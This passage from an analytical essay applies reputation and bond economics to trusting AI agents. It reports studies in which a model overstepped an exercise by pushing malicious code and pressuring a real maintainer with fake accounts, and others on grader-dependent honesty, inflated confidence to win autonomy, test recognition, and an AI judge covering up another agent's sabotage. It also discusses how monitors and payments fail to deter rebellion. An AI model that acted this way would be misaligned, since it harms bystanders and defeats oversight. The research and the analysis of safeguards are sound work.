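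Honest sellers also spend less on quality when the bond is larger, because extra business is then worth less to them. They spend less when their ratings are already high, and more when their record is mature. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest bond that prevents defection. Their results on quality assume that sellers never defect, so they describe how a bond reduces spending on quality in a market where it has already prevented defection.

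### Forged ratings in AI-agent registries

Ratings in this model follow the seller's conduct, but actual ratings of AI agents often don't. ERC-8004, a standard for blockchain registries of AI agents, went live on Ethereum in January 2026. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except its owner or authorised operators can rate it. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 pieces of feedback registered under the standard on 26 blockchains.

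*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every registration and rating on three of these blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Only 3 percent of the registered agents on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had a valid description that listed at least one service. The ratings were of even lower quality than the registrations.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
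|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as part of a coordinated group | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of manipulating a score | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

The registry bars owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can open another account for a few cents and use that. The registry also accepts almost any number as a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, so a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero.

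The flags are based on signs such as a shared source of funds, which doesn't prove fraud because one company may pay for several honest reviewers. But more than 98 percent of the ratings included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task, so a buyer has little evidence for telling an honest rating from a false one.

### Trust that new names cannot increase

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) replaces the rating with a sum of money. Each participant trusts others up to a limited amount. A payment goes through only if one or more chains of trust from the buyer to the seller can together cover the full payment.

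In the example, A and C are honest and B is not. A and C each trust B's side with 10. Every payment from the honest participants to B's side has to pass through one of these two links, so B can take at most 20 at any moment. That limit stays the same even if B invents four more identities and has them trust one another with 1,000 each. In a rating system, by contrast, the four could have given one another perfect scores.

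The program sets trust aside as soon as a payment begins, so two payments can't rely on the same 10. If the buyer complains afterwards, that trust is permanently lost. If he is satisfied, it becomes available again, and his direct trust in the seller increases by the amount of the payment. If he gives no feedback before the deadline, the program just releases the trust it set aside.

A new seller can pay a nonrefundable fee of 10 to be trusted with her first 10. If she then cheats someone out of 10, she has gained nothing. The fee works like Friedman and Resnick's dues, except that it grows with the amount at stake.

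Zhang and colleagues tested AgentValve with up to 10,000 false identities. They compared it with two rules that had no overall limit and allowed larger payments to sellers whose positive ratings were more numerous or had a greater total value. Under these rules, honest buyers could lose 10,000 times as much with 10,000 false identities as with one, while their possible loss under AgentValve did not change. This result follows from the design, so the test mainly confirms that the program works as intended.

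Honest sellers lose some business in return. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network of 1,055 participants from Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments on it. The network could not carry 44 percent of them under any settings, and only half went through even under the loosest settings they tested. In larger, better connected simulated markets, nearly all payments succeeded.

Like the Basel rule on large exposures, AgentValve limits losses without making B honest. It also limits only how much buyers can lose at any one time, not their total losses. If they don't notice that B has cheated them, the program releases the 20 after the deadline and B can take it again, so they lose 200 over ten unnoticed rounds. The loss grows faster if buyers are satisfied by mistake, because a buyer who trusted B with 10 and was happy with his purchase now trusts B with 20. For judgments that nobody can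 check, such a system would raise the limit after every successful deception.

### Fifty copies of one adviser

Many software identities can also share one future. Suppose a client uses 50 copies of the same AI model as advisers, and δV is 90 and g is 1 for each copy. If he would dismiss all of them after catching one betraying him, the copies would together lose 50 × 90 = 4,500. It may seem that he can trust each copy with a stake of 4,500, since a copy that defected would gain no more than the group would lose.

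But if all 50 defected together, they would gain 225,000 and still lose only 4,500, because he can dismiss them only once. So he has to keep their combined stakes within 4,500, or 90 each if he divides it equally. He could have entrusted that much to each copy without collective punishment.

Collective punishment does let him divide the total unequally. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) examines when meeting in several markets makes it easier for firms to collude. Suppose a firm could gain 60 by undercutting a cartel in one market and 110 in another, and would later lose 90 in whichever market it cheated. The cartel then survives only in the first market. If cheating in either market ends the cartel in both, a firm that cheats at all would cheat in both at once. It would gain 170 and lose 180, so it does better by keeping to both agreements. The surplus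 of 30 in the first market more than covers the shortfall of 20 in the second. If the two markets were identical, neither would have a surplus to cover a shortfall in the other, and linking them would change nothing.

In the same way, the client could give ten copies stakes of 450 and the rest nothing. This is safe only if each copy counts the others' losses as its own, because a copy that cared only about its own future would gain 450 by defecting and lose 90. A client who doesn't know how the copies regard one another would therefore do better to give each copy stakes of 90, which is safe in both cases.

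The limit of 4,500 also assumes that he is certain to discover a joint betrayal. Copies of one model may all slant an answer the same way, in which case using more of them does not improve his chance of noticing. If that chance is one in five, the safe total falls to 900, or 18 per copy.

Collective punishment also makes mistakes more harmful. Suppose he wrongly accuses each honest copy in one period out of a hundred. If he dismisses only the copy he accuses, its stake cap is about 82. If he dismisses all 50 whenever he accuses one, he has a 39 percent chance of dismissing them all in any period, even if every copy is honest. Each copy then has less future to protect, so its cap falls to about 12. Collective punishment is therefore worth considering only when accusations are almost never wrong.

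### A record that outlasts the agent

Although a dismissed copy loses any future dealings, an agent's good record can remain in use after the agent is gone. When a developer replaces an AI model, the new version may take over the old one's name, customers and ratings. The ERC-8004 registries allow this because each identity is a token that its owner can transfer, and the owner can also replace the file that describes the AI agent. The ratings stay with the identity, so a buyer may see a record that different software earned for a different owner.

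The old version's record is some evidence about the new version, but it can raise a client's confidence only so far. Suppose he is 99 percent sure that the old version was trustworthy. He thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the new one has the same motives, and if it doesn't, he gives it a 50 percent chance of being trustworthy. His confidence in the new version is then 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 89 percent. No number of additional good answers from the old version could have raised that above 90 percent. To become more confident, he has to learn how alike the two versions are or watch the new one.

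He could insist that every version start from nothing, but this would weaken the company's incentive to stay honest. In the example from Gatta and colleagues, the restart cost of 5 kept sellers honest up to a volume of about 45. A company about to launch a new version under a new name will pay that cost anyway, so it loses nothing by having the old version take the customers' money first, whatever the volume.

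Letting the record pass to the next holder has the opposite effects. Friedman and Resnick describe two models by Steven Tadelis of sellers who can trade their names. In one, names pass from more skilled sellers to less skilled ones, so a good name still signals skill, but less strongly. In the other, a seller who can privately sell her name when she leaves has a reason to protect it until then. The adviser with a final stake of 60 needed a pension of about 67 one period later to stay honest. A name she could sell for 67 at that point would work just as well, provided any betrayal came to light before the sale.

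The client can avoid the conflict by keeping separate records for the company and for each version. He can hold the company responsible for what all its versions do, so that it can't escape a bad record by launching a new version, and still treat each version's good conduct mainly as evidence about that version. This disciplines the company, but it disciplines the AI model only if the model cares what happens to the company or to its own successors.

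### A planned retirement date

If the model cares only about its own future, it has less to lose as its retirement approaches. Suppose a model is in the basic adviser's position, and the client will keep giving it the usual rewards, worth 10 a period, until a retirement date they both know. The stake cap is about 59 with ten such periods still to come, 37 with five, 9 with one, and zero at the last decision. If the client instead cut the rewards along with the stakes, the earlier caps would collapse too, as they do in any relationship with a known end.

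Keeping the retirement date uncertain helps. If the model has a one in ten chance of retirement after each period, it also lasts ten periods on average, but its cap stays at about 43 throughout. Friedman and Resnick likewise assume that players don't know when they will leave, since players who knew could defect just before leaving. A developer loses this protection if it replaces its models on a regular schedule, because a model that knows the schedule can guess its own retirement date.

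The client may want to move large decisions to the successor before then. But the successor will have hardly any record of its own, and the old version's record can raise his confidence in it only by a limited amount. He can therefore safely entrust less to the two of them around a handover than he could to the old version in mid-career, and he should schedule his largest decisions for another time.

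## Whether good conduct at low stakes carries over in AI systems

Even a client who uses the same version of an AI model for years learns from its record only how it handles tasks he can check. If he relies on it for a large judgment that nobody can check, he is assuming that it will behave as it did on the small tasks. This assumption can fail in three ways. The model may behave well only until the stakes are high enough to make misconduct worthwhile, as a patient bad adviser would. It may behave differently when a task looks like a test. Or it may be honest throughout but less able on the harder task.

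A longer record does little to rule out faults that small tasks don't reveal. Suppose a model has made no mistakes on small tasks, but its client still sees a 5 percent chance that it is waiting for higher stakes to misbehave, a 10 percent chance that it behaves well only when tested, and a 20 percent chance that the large question is too hard for it. If these chances are independent, the probability of good advice is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 68 percent. Another thousand good answers on small tasks would hardly change that, because a model with any of these faults would have given them too.

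The no-defection condition assumes that the model weighs the stakes when deciding whether to defect. Its conduct may instead be a habit from training that doesn't depend on the stakes. In that case, raising or lowering them would not make a dishonest model honest or lead an honest one to defect.

### Patience or habit

A repeated game could show whether a particular model is honest out of calculation or habit. Suppose a model earns 5 in each of ten rounds by being honest. Cheating earns it an extra 10, or an extra 100 in the eighth round, but ends the game. A model that calculates would be honest for seven rounds and cheat in the eighth. If the eighth round were like the others, it would wait until the tenth. If it didn't know when the game would end, it might never cheat. A model acting from habit would play the same way in all three versions. Even a well-timed betrayal would not prove that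 the model calculates, since it might be repeating textbook analyses of such games, so researchers would also have to try tasks that don't look like games.

Three studies from 2026 bear on whether good conduct carries over, but none used a repeated game. They varied what a model believed about its surroundings, what it believed about its grader, or how much a selection rule rewarded acting alone. They are therefore better evidence about a model's habits than about how much weight it gives to future payoffs.

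Much of the bad conduct that testers have seen so far doesn't look like that of an agent waiting for a larger stake. Such an agent would avoid cheating in a test, where it gains little and examiners may read everything it does. But in *Updates on AISI's work*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current misbehaviour as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly aimed at scoring well in training and evaluations.

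Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic case as a model that wants a high reward on the current episode, meaning the task in front of it. If it wants nothing else, its continuation value is zero. It has no reason to wait for a larger stake, but the threat of replacement doesn't restrain it either. The client can influence it only through what it expects to happen within the same task.

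### An attack that did not depend on the target being simulated

In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 an exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the test ran with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that a human rejected the code and that investigators found no real-world harm.

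Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated characters. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this belief explained the attack. They went back to the point just before the model submitted the malicious code and edited the summary of earlier work that it would continue from. In each of up to 16 edits, they suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise or that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator standing in for the internet, or asked it about the maintainer.

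With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3 to 31 percent.

A client who had tested Mythos 5 by asking direct questions would have been satisfied with its answers but would have badly misjudged how it behaves. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and conduct in just three models.

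The models did not wait for the stakes to rise before attacking, and often they did not seem to weigh the harm at all. Depending on the model, 11 to 57 percent of the runs with an attack included explicit reasoning about real-world harm.

When Mythos 5 did explain why it thought the maintainer was simulated, its reasons were often poor. For example, it found a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the project and concluded that the maintainer was an AI, although a human who uses such assistants would keep the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. They suggest that Mythos 5's training in good conduct may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they did not test that explanation.

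They also warn that such reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it, because it makes the action look acceptable. The detection probability may then be lowest on the decisions where the model defects.

### Better conduct or better recognition of tests

Some newer models behaved better in simulations of this kind. According to eWeek, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs with Mythos 5.1, compared with roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues had no attacks to analyse from Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model. But in September, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

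The improvement in Anthropic's models may also be smaller than it looks. Opus 5.5 more often reasoned that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend), and models that suspect this generally don't attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

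The attack rate measured in tests can fall simply because a model suspects tests more often. Suppose a model attacks in 30 percent of the runs in which it doesn't suspect a test and never attacks when it does. If it suspects a test in 90 runs out of 100, examiners will see attacks in 3 percent of runs. If the next version suspects a test in 99 runs out of 100, they will see attacks in only 0.3 percent. Yet both versions attack 30 percent of the time in real work that arouses no suspicion.

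A client also cannot assume that models always behave better in tests than in real work. Mythos 5 treated its belief that its targets were simulated as a reason to continue. A model may behave better because it thinks it is being judged, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, partly because some models also say this in real use.

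### Honesty that depends on the grader

Training can make a model's good conduct depend on what it predicts someone will reward. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

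Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether models follow what graders reward or what another authority prefers, by changing what the models believed about each. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers. In the first copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, while the other authority prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. The other authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional European regulation.

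The grader gap is the difference between the two copies in how often they use the feature. If the copy whose grader likes comprehensions writes them 80 percent of the time and the other copy 30 percent, the gap is 50 percentage points. The gap would be zero for a model that ignored both authorities and negative for one that followed the grader's opponent.

The gap tended to grow from early to late versions of o3. It stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

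Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to honesty. The documents now implied either that the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the job. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. An early version of o3 behaved much the same whichever belief it held, but a late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded.

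The researchers checked whether the gap measures what it should by testing models whose motives they knew more about. One was gpt-oss-120b, an open model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a second model that had picked up this behaviour less strongly. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models to each flatter a single authority, and the method identified the right authority every time on short programming tasks.

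This is good evidence that a model's honesty on checkable tasks can depend on what it believes about grading. A client who can't check a judgment can't grade its accuracy, so he has little reason to expect the same honesty there. The study is weaker evidence about patience, because Højmark and colleagues did not test whether a model would give up reward now to gain more later. Their definition of reward-seeking covers both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to protect some other goal, and only the second has a reason to plan beyond the task.

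Released models go through safety training, so their gaps may be smaller. However, Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour may change only what a model believes about the grader, not its motives.

### Overstated confidence near an approval threshold

A client might ask the model how confident it is in each answer and let it act alone only when its confidence is high enough. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, show that this gives the model a reason to exaggerate if its training rewards both accurate confidence and acting alone. Write a for its actual chance of success, which the client can't see, and r for the chance it reports. Its payoff is

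−w<sub>C</sub>(r − a)² + w<sub>A</sub>q(r)R.

The first term penalises inaccurate reports by the square of the error, a standard measure called the Brier score. In the second term, q(r) is the chance that the client approves and R is the reward for the task if he does. The weights w<sub>C</sub> and w<sub>A</sub> set how much accuracy and autonomy count.

If approval becomes gradually more likely as r rises, the payoff is highest where a slightly higher report would cost as much accuracy as it gained in approval. For a small w<sub>A</sub>, this means that the model overstates its chance of success by about

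r − a ≈ [w<sub>A</sub>/(2w<sub>C</sub>)] × R × q′(a),

where q′(a) is how steeply approval rises with reported confidence near a. Suppose w<sub>C</sub> is 1, w<sub>A</sub> is 0.04, R is 1, and each extra percentage point of confidence raises the chance of approval by two points. The model then overstates its confidence by 0.02 × 2, or four percentage points. It would have no reason to exaggerate if approval did not depend on its report, but then the client would learn nothing useful from asking.

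With a sharp threshold t, a model whose actual chance is below t either reports it accurately and has to ask permission, or reports exactly t. It exaggerates when

w<sub>A</sub>R > w<sub>C</sub>(t − a)².

How far it will exaggerate depends on the reward for the task. With the same weights and a threshold of 90 percent, the limits are as follows:

| Reward for the task (R) | Actual chance of success above which the model reports 90% | Largest overstatement |
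|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 86% | 4 points |
| 0.25 | 80% | 10 points |
| 1 | 70% | 20 points |

A client who checked only tasks with a reward of 0.04 would find the model's confidence nearly accurate. On tasks with a reward of 1, the same model might report 90 percent confidence when its real chance of success was barely above 70 percent. The model treats each task separately and exaggerates more on the larger ones because the same exaggeration earns more there, not because it was waiting for them. It doesn't need to calculate this, because training that rewards the payoff could produce the behaviour as a habit.

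If all tasks carry the same reward, the client can correct for the exaggeration by raising the threshold. When R is 1, a threshold of 90 percent lets through the tasks where the model has at least a 70 percent chance of success. But if he needs a 90 percent chance, no threshold is high enough, because a model with an 80 percent chance would report 100 percent.

He could also compare the model's reports with its results, but this takes many results. By Lovén and colleagues' bound, about 600 checked answers are enough to detect a ten-point overstatement with at most a 5 percent risk of either kind of error, and a five-point overstatement takes about 2,400. If nobody can check the answers, there is no penalty for inaccuracy, and nothing in the formula limits the exaggeration.

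Lovén and colleagues prove a general result from this. When some tasks are beyond a model's reliable ability, it can't always choose the most useful action while also reporting its confidence accurately and acting without permission. It can do any two of these if it gives up the third, by choosing safer but less useful actions, overstating its confidence, or asking permission when it is unsure.

### What the 540 configurations tested

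Lovén and colleagues tested the formula with Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, on 100 tasks in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. The model answered each task many times, and a program chose the answer with the highest payoff. The program measured the model's confidence in each answer by the probabilities the model had assigned to its words. The researchers tested all 540 combinations of six settings for the number of answers to choose from (between 1 and 32), six weights on autonomy, three approval thresholds and five random seeds.

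When the payoff rewarded only accuracy, choosing from 32 answers instead of taking the first one cut the average Brier error by half. At the largest weight on autonomy, the error was 41 percent higher than with no weight on it. The confidence levels of the chosen answers also clustered just above the threshold. With a threshold of 70 percent, on tasks where the model was usually right less than 70 percent of the time, about 66 percent of the chosen answers had a confidence between 70 and 80 percent, compared with 19 percent when the program took the first answer. Two other small models showed the same pattern.

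However, the program optimized for the payoff and the model did not, so the experiment confirms which answers the payoff favours but doesn't show that training would teach a model to exaggerate. Lovén and colleagues prove that some common kinds of training would push an accurate model towards overstatement. But if the threshold is sharp, training that changes the model only in small steps may leave it accurate. If the actual chance is 75 percent, reporting 80 makes the model less accurate without winning approval, and it would have to report 90 before exaggerating raised its payoff.

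The experiment also illustrates the third way good conduct can fail to carry over. The model was much too confident on tasks it often failed, even when the program chose answers at random, so the reward for autonomy cannot have been the cause. When the researchers asked the model to state its confidence in an earlier run, it claimed 100 percent in 93 percent of the selected answers and 95 percent in the rest, whether or not they were right. A more capable model may know its limits better, but a model that doesn't know them can build an honest record on easy tasks and still confidently give bad advice on a hard one.

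Lovén and colleagues propose two remedies for the conflict of incentives. The client can fix in advance which tasks the model may do alone and under what conditions, and send the rest to a trusted person or a more capable system. The client must be able to enforce these rules, because the model would still gain by exaggerating its confidence. Alternatively, the client can get the confidence report from a separate critic that gets no reward for approval and is trained only for accuracy. This critic needs as much information as the model has about the model's chance of success, and tasks it blocks are not done.

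Both remedies are harder to apply to judgments that nobody can check. Nobody can measure the critic's accuracy on those judgments, so the client would have to hope that the critic's accuracy on checkable tasks carried over. And a client who already has someone he can trust with the large question has less need of the model.

### Reasons to expect good conduct to carry over

Habits can also work in the client's favour. A human adviser who calculates will betray the client once she can gain more by doing so than the relationship is worth to her. A model that has learned to be honest may answer truthfully without considering what it could gain by lying. If so, its conduct on small tasks would be better evidence of how it will act at high stakes than the adviser's would be.

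Some tests have looked for serious misconduct and not found it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while acting as coding assistants in an AI lab. It found no confirmed cases, although two of the models often refused to help with the research. UK AISI also tested two newer Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Neither attempted sabotage spontaneously, and both refused much less often, but UK AISI could not rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised the tests. Mythos Preview also continued sabotage that was already under way at about twice the rate of an older model, Opus 4.6.

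Serious misconduct may also be rare outside unusual conditions. After four incidents in which a faulty test set-up had left Claude models connected to the open internet, Anthropic looked for others by having Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This suggests that such incidents are rare, but it is less reassuring about subtle misconduct, because a reviewing model might accept the kind of excuse that Mythos 5 gave for its attack.

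Even the more worrying studies contain some encouraging results. Mythos 5 attacked in every run without an explicit instruction not to, but it obeyed that instruction in 22 of 25 runs. The early version of o3 was about equally honest whatever it believed about its grader. Lovén and colleagues found that selecting for accuracy alone made confidence more accurate. So good conduct was more robust when the instructions were explicit and the rewards did not favour anything else.

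The client can also return the same version of a model to the same point in a task, change one fact, such as the size of the stake, and see whether the model's conduct changes, which he could never do with a human adviser. Järviniemi and colleagues did this by changing the maintainer's identity. But the method works only if the model does not recognise the replay as a simulation. They left out GPT-6 Astra because it did so too often for them to trust the results.

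## Setting a stake limit for an AI system

A stake limit deters defection only if whoever chooses to defect would lose something if discovered. A human adviser who defects risks her own income. With an AI system, the model makes the judgments, but the company that runs it would lose the income. The principal therefore has to decide whose continuation value to count before calculating a limit.

### Whose future is at risk

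Suppose a public agency pays a company, the operator, to run an AI system that judges applications for research grants. The agency will cancel the contract if it catches the system slanting its judgments. The operator's managers might want to make the system favour applicants who pay them, but the threat of losing the contract gives them a reason not to. The system might also slant its judgments when the managers want honest ones. In that case, the threat deters the system only if losing the contract would interfere with its goals.

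DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that AI models usually have nothing of this kind to lose. A scientist who hides a failed check to make a simulation look successful risks her career. Engineers may retrain or shut down a model that does the same, but it has no career or professional standing, and the consequences fall on the people and institutions responsible for it. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, likewise notes that AI agents don't inherently respond to career or reputational incentives.

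The operator's revenue can still protect the agency from a model's misconduct, because an operator with a lot to lose has a reason to test the model and block harmful actions. If each slanted judgment costs the operator 53,000 on average, the operator should be willing to spend up to that much to prevent one. DeBardeleben points out that the threat of liability has to lead to controls that work before the model acts, because otherwise it mainly determines who pays afterwards.

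Developers could instead try to train a model to value its own continued use. DeBardeleben warns that such a model might resist shutdown or conceal its defects to keep its authority. This training would raise V, but it might also lower p by giving the model a reason to avoid detection.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes paying AI models and letting them spend the money, subject to some vetting, so that they have something to lose by rebelling. A model that valued every extra dollar equally would require enormous payments. If it thought it had an even chance of seizing all the resources in the universe, it would cooperate only for more than half of them. Forethought therefore suggests training models to value each extra dollar less than the one before. In the paper's main example, the model values wealth of w dollars at 1 − e<sup>−0.01w</sup>, which never exceeds 1.

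Suppose this model sees a 50 percent chance that a rebellion would succeed and a 51 percent chance that humans would pay it as promised. It cooperates for a payment of x dollars if

0.51(1 − e<sup>−0.01x</sup>) > 0.5,

which requires about $394. If the model discounts the future at 10 percent a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day is worth that much.

For such a model, the size of a large stake hardly matters, because a billion dollars is worth almost no more to it than a thousand. It compares the chance of payment with the chance of a successful rebellion. If it thought a rebellion had a 52 percent chance of success, no payment would be enough. A model can also be too cautious. Forethought notes that an extremely risk-averse model would rather steal $10 with near certainty than take a 51 percent chance of $394. A much less cautious model, with 0.000001 in the formula instead of 0.01, would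 need about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. Forethought recommends paying every copy, since copies may not care about one another's income. The proposal works only if developers can train such preferences, so a principal can't assume that the model he uses has them.

Sometimes neither an operator nor the model has an ongoing relationship to lose. An agency that runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers has no operator to dismiss, and the prospect of being replaced may not affect the model's behavior. A limit can then only contain losses, so the agency should base it on how large a loss it could absorb. Anyone who sets a limit should state whom or what they expect it to deter, if anything, because a limit that deters an operator may not restrain a model.

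### A cap for grant judgments

Suppose the agency relies on the operator's self-interest. The operator nets 20,000 a month more from the contract than it could earn elsewhere, and its monthly discount factor is 0.99. V is then 20,000/(1 − 0.99), or 2 million.

The agency starts by listing every decision it would delegate, because some decisions control others. Scoring an application affects one grant, but choosing the expert reviewers for a research programme may affect every grant in it, so the stake in that choice is the value of the whole programme.

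Next, the agency estimates the most anyone could gain by slanting one of these decisions. It uses the maximum rather than the average because a dishonest operator would choose the most profitable case. If applicants would pay bribes of up to a fifth of a grant, g is 0.2. If the agency can't estimate this, it can set g at 1, as though the operator could keep the whole grant.

Some gains are hard to value. The operator might favour research that helps its other products, and a model might favour a line of research for reasons nobody knows. DeBardeleben gives the example of an AI agent that must rescue a failed physics simulation and can make it finish by removing the diagnostic that shows a problem. The agent gains only a completed task. If the agency can't put an upper limit on the gain, it can't calculate a cap that deters, so it has to settle for limiting its losses.

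The agency then needs p and T. Suppose auditors re-examine a random 5 percent of judgments, an audit catches slanting 60 percent of the time, and discovery takes 12 months. The chance of discovery is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. With g at 1 and no bond, the general no-defection condition gives a cap of

0.03 × 0.99<sup>12</sup> × 2,000,000 ≈ 53,000.

If the operator could capture only a fifth of each grant, the cap would be about 266,000.

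The 60 percent is hard to establish. The agency could plant slanted judgments among those it sends to the auditors and count how many they catch. If they caught 12 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 36 to 81 percent, which puts the cap between about 32,000 and 72,000. The agency should use the lower cap, especially since planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones.

Auditors also need to be independent of the system they check. DeBardeleben describes simulated experiments by Anthropic in which an AI agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed. An AI judge reviewed the record but declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection. If the agency used a similar model as its auditor, p could be close to zero for any slant that both models favoured.

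The agency can raise the cap by auditing more, getting results sooner or asking for a bond. The table varies one term of the original arrangement at a time.

| Arrangement | Cap on each judgment |
|---|---|
| Original terms, one judgment slanted | 53,000 |
| Discovery after 3 months instead of 12 | 58,000 |
| Bond of 1 million | 80,000 |
| Half of judgments audited | 532,000 |
| 50 judgments slanted together | 28,000 |
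| 600 judgments slanted together | 3,000 |

The bond adds little to the cap because the operator has only a 3 percent chance of losing it. To raise the cap as much as auditing half of the judgments does, the bond would have to be 18 million. Auditing more judgments is often cheaper than increasing the bond. If an audit costs 2,000, auditing half of the judgments instead of 5 percent raises the average cost from 100 to 1,000 per judgment.

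The number of judgments at risk at once matters just as much, and it includes every judgment made before the first audit results arrive. If the agency asks for 50 judgments a year, the chance of catching at least one slant among them is 78 percent, and the cap on each is about 28,000. If it asks for 50 a month, 600 judgments are at risk at once and the cap falls to about 3,000. Quicker audits hardly change the cap when only one judgment is at risk, but they raise it a great deal when many are. With results after three months, only 150 judgments would be at risk, and the cap on each would be about 13,000.

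These figures assume that the auditors' chances of catching different slants are independent. Suppose instead that they have a 60 percent chance of being able to recognise a particular kind of slant, and otherwise miss it every time. With 50 judgments open, the cap then falls from 28,000 to about 20,000. The agency also has to count the judgments of every copy of the model working under the contract, since the operator can lose the contract only once.

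A grant of 5 million is far above all of these caps, and the agency can't divide the decision to award it into a hundred independent ones. Even if the agency were certain to discover a slant after a year, the cap would be only about 1.8 million, because the operator's contract isn't worth enough. The operator would also have to post a bond of about 3.6 million. The agency could pay the grant in instalments, but someone would then have to judge progress before each payment. It could also let the system summarise the applications and leave the decision to people, but that lowers the stake only if they would notice a slanted summary.

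Refusing to delegate anything above the cap can also mean losing useful work. Suppose AI review saves the agency 3,000 per application compared with a human panel, and the agency estimates a 1 percent chance that the system will slant its judgment on a grant of 200,000 and waste the whole sum. The expected loss is 2,000, so delegating still benefits the agency by 1,000 on average, although the grant is well above the cap of 53,000. The cap marks only the point where the operator's self-interest stops protecting the agency. Above it, the agency needs another reason to believe that slanting is rare, and it must be able to absorb an occasional loss of 200,000.

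### When to raise or lower the limit

The agency should raise the limit when the operator has more to lose, the audits improve or the possible gain shrinks. A good record alone isn't enough reason to raise it, though clean audits count for more if the doubt is about the model's ability.

The limit also has to fall when V does, even if nobody has done anything wrong. Suppose the contract has two years left and the operator doesn't expect the agency to renew it. A slant today would be discovered after a year, so the operator would lose only the second year's income, worth about 227,000 at that point. The limit drops from 53,000 to about 6,000. In the last year it is zero, unless the agency holds a bond until the final audits are complete.

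A milder penalty for a first offence lowers the cap from the start. If the agency would halve the operator's work after a slanted judgment instead of cancelling the contract, the operator risks only 1 million, and the cap is about 27,000 instead of 53,000. The cap stays at about 27,000 after the work is halved, even if the agency would cancel the contract for a second offence, because the operator has only 1 million left to lose.

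A new version of the model also requires new estimates. The operator still has the same contract to lose, but the new model may slant its judgments in ways the auditors haven't learned to recognise.

### Authority that grows with reputation

Several recent proposals limit what AI agents may do, but none of those discussed here uses V to calculate the limit. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, 2026) comes closest. It describes markets in which people and AI agents hand tasks to one another. Agents that have earned little trust would face mandatory oversight and caps on the value of their transactions, while agents with a good reputation would work with little interference. An agent that damaged its reputation would earn less in future.

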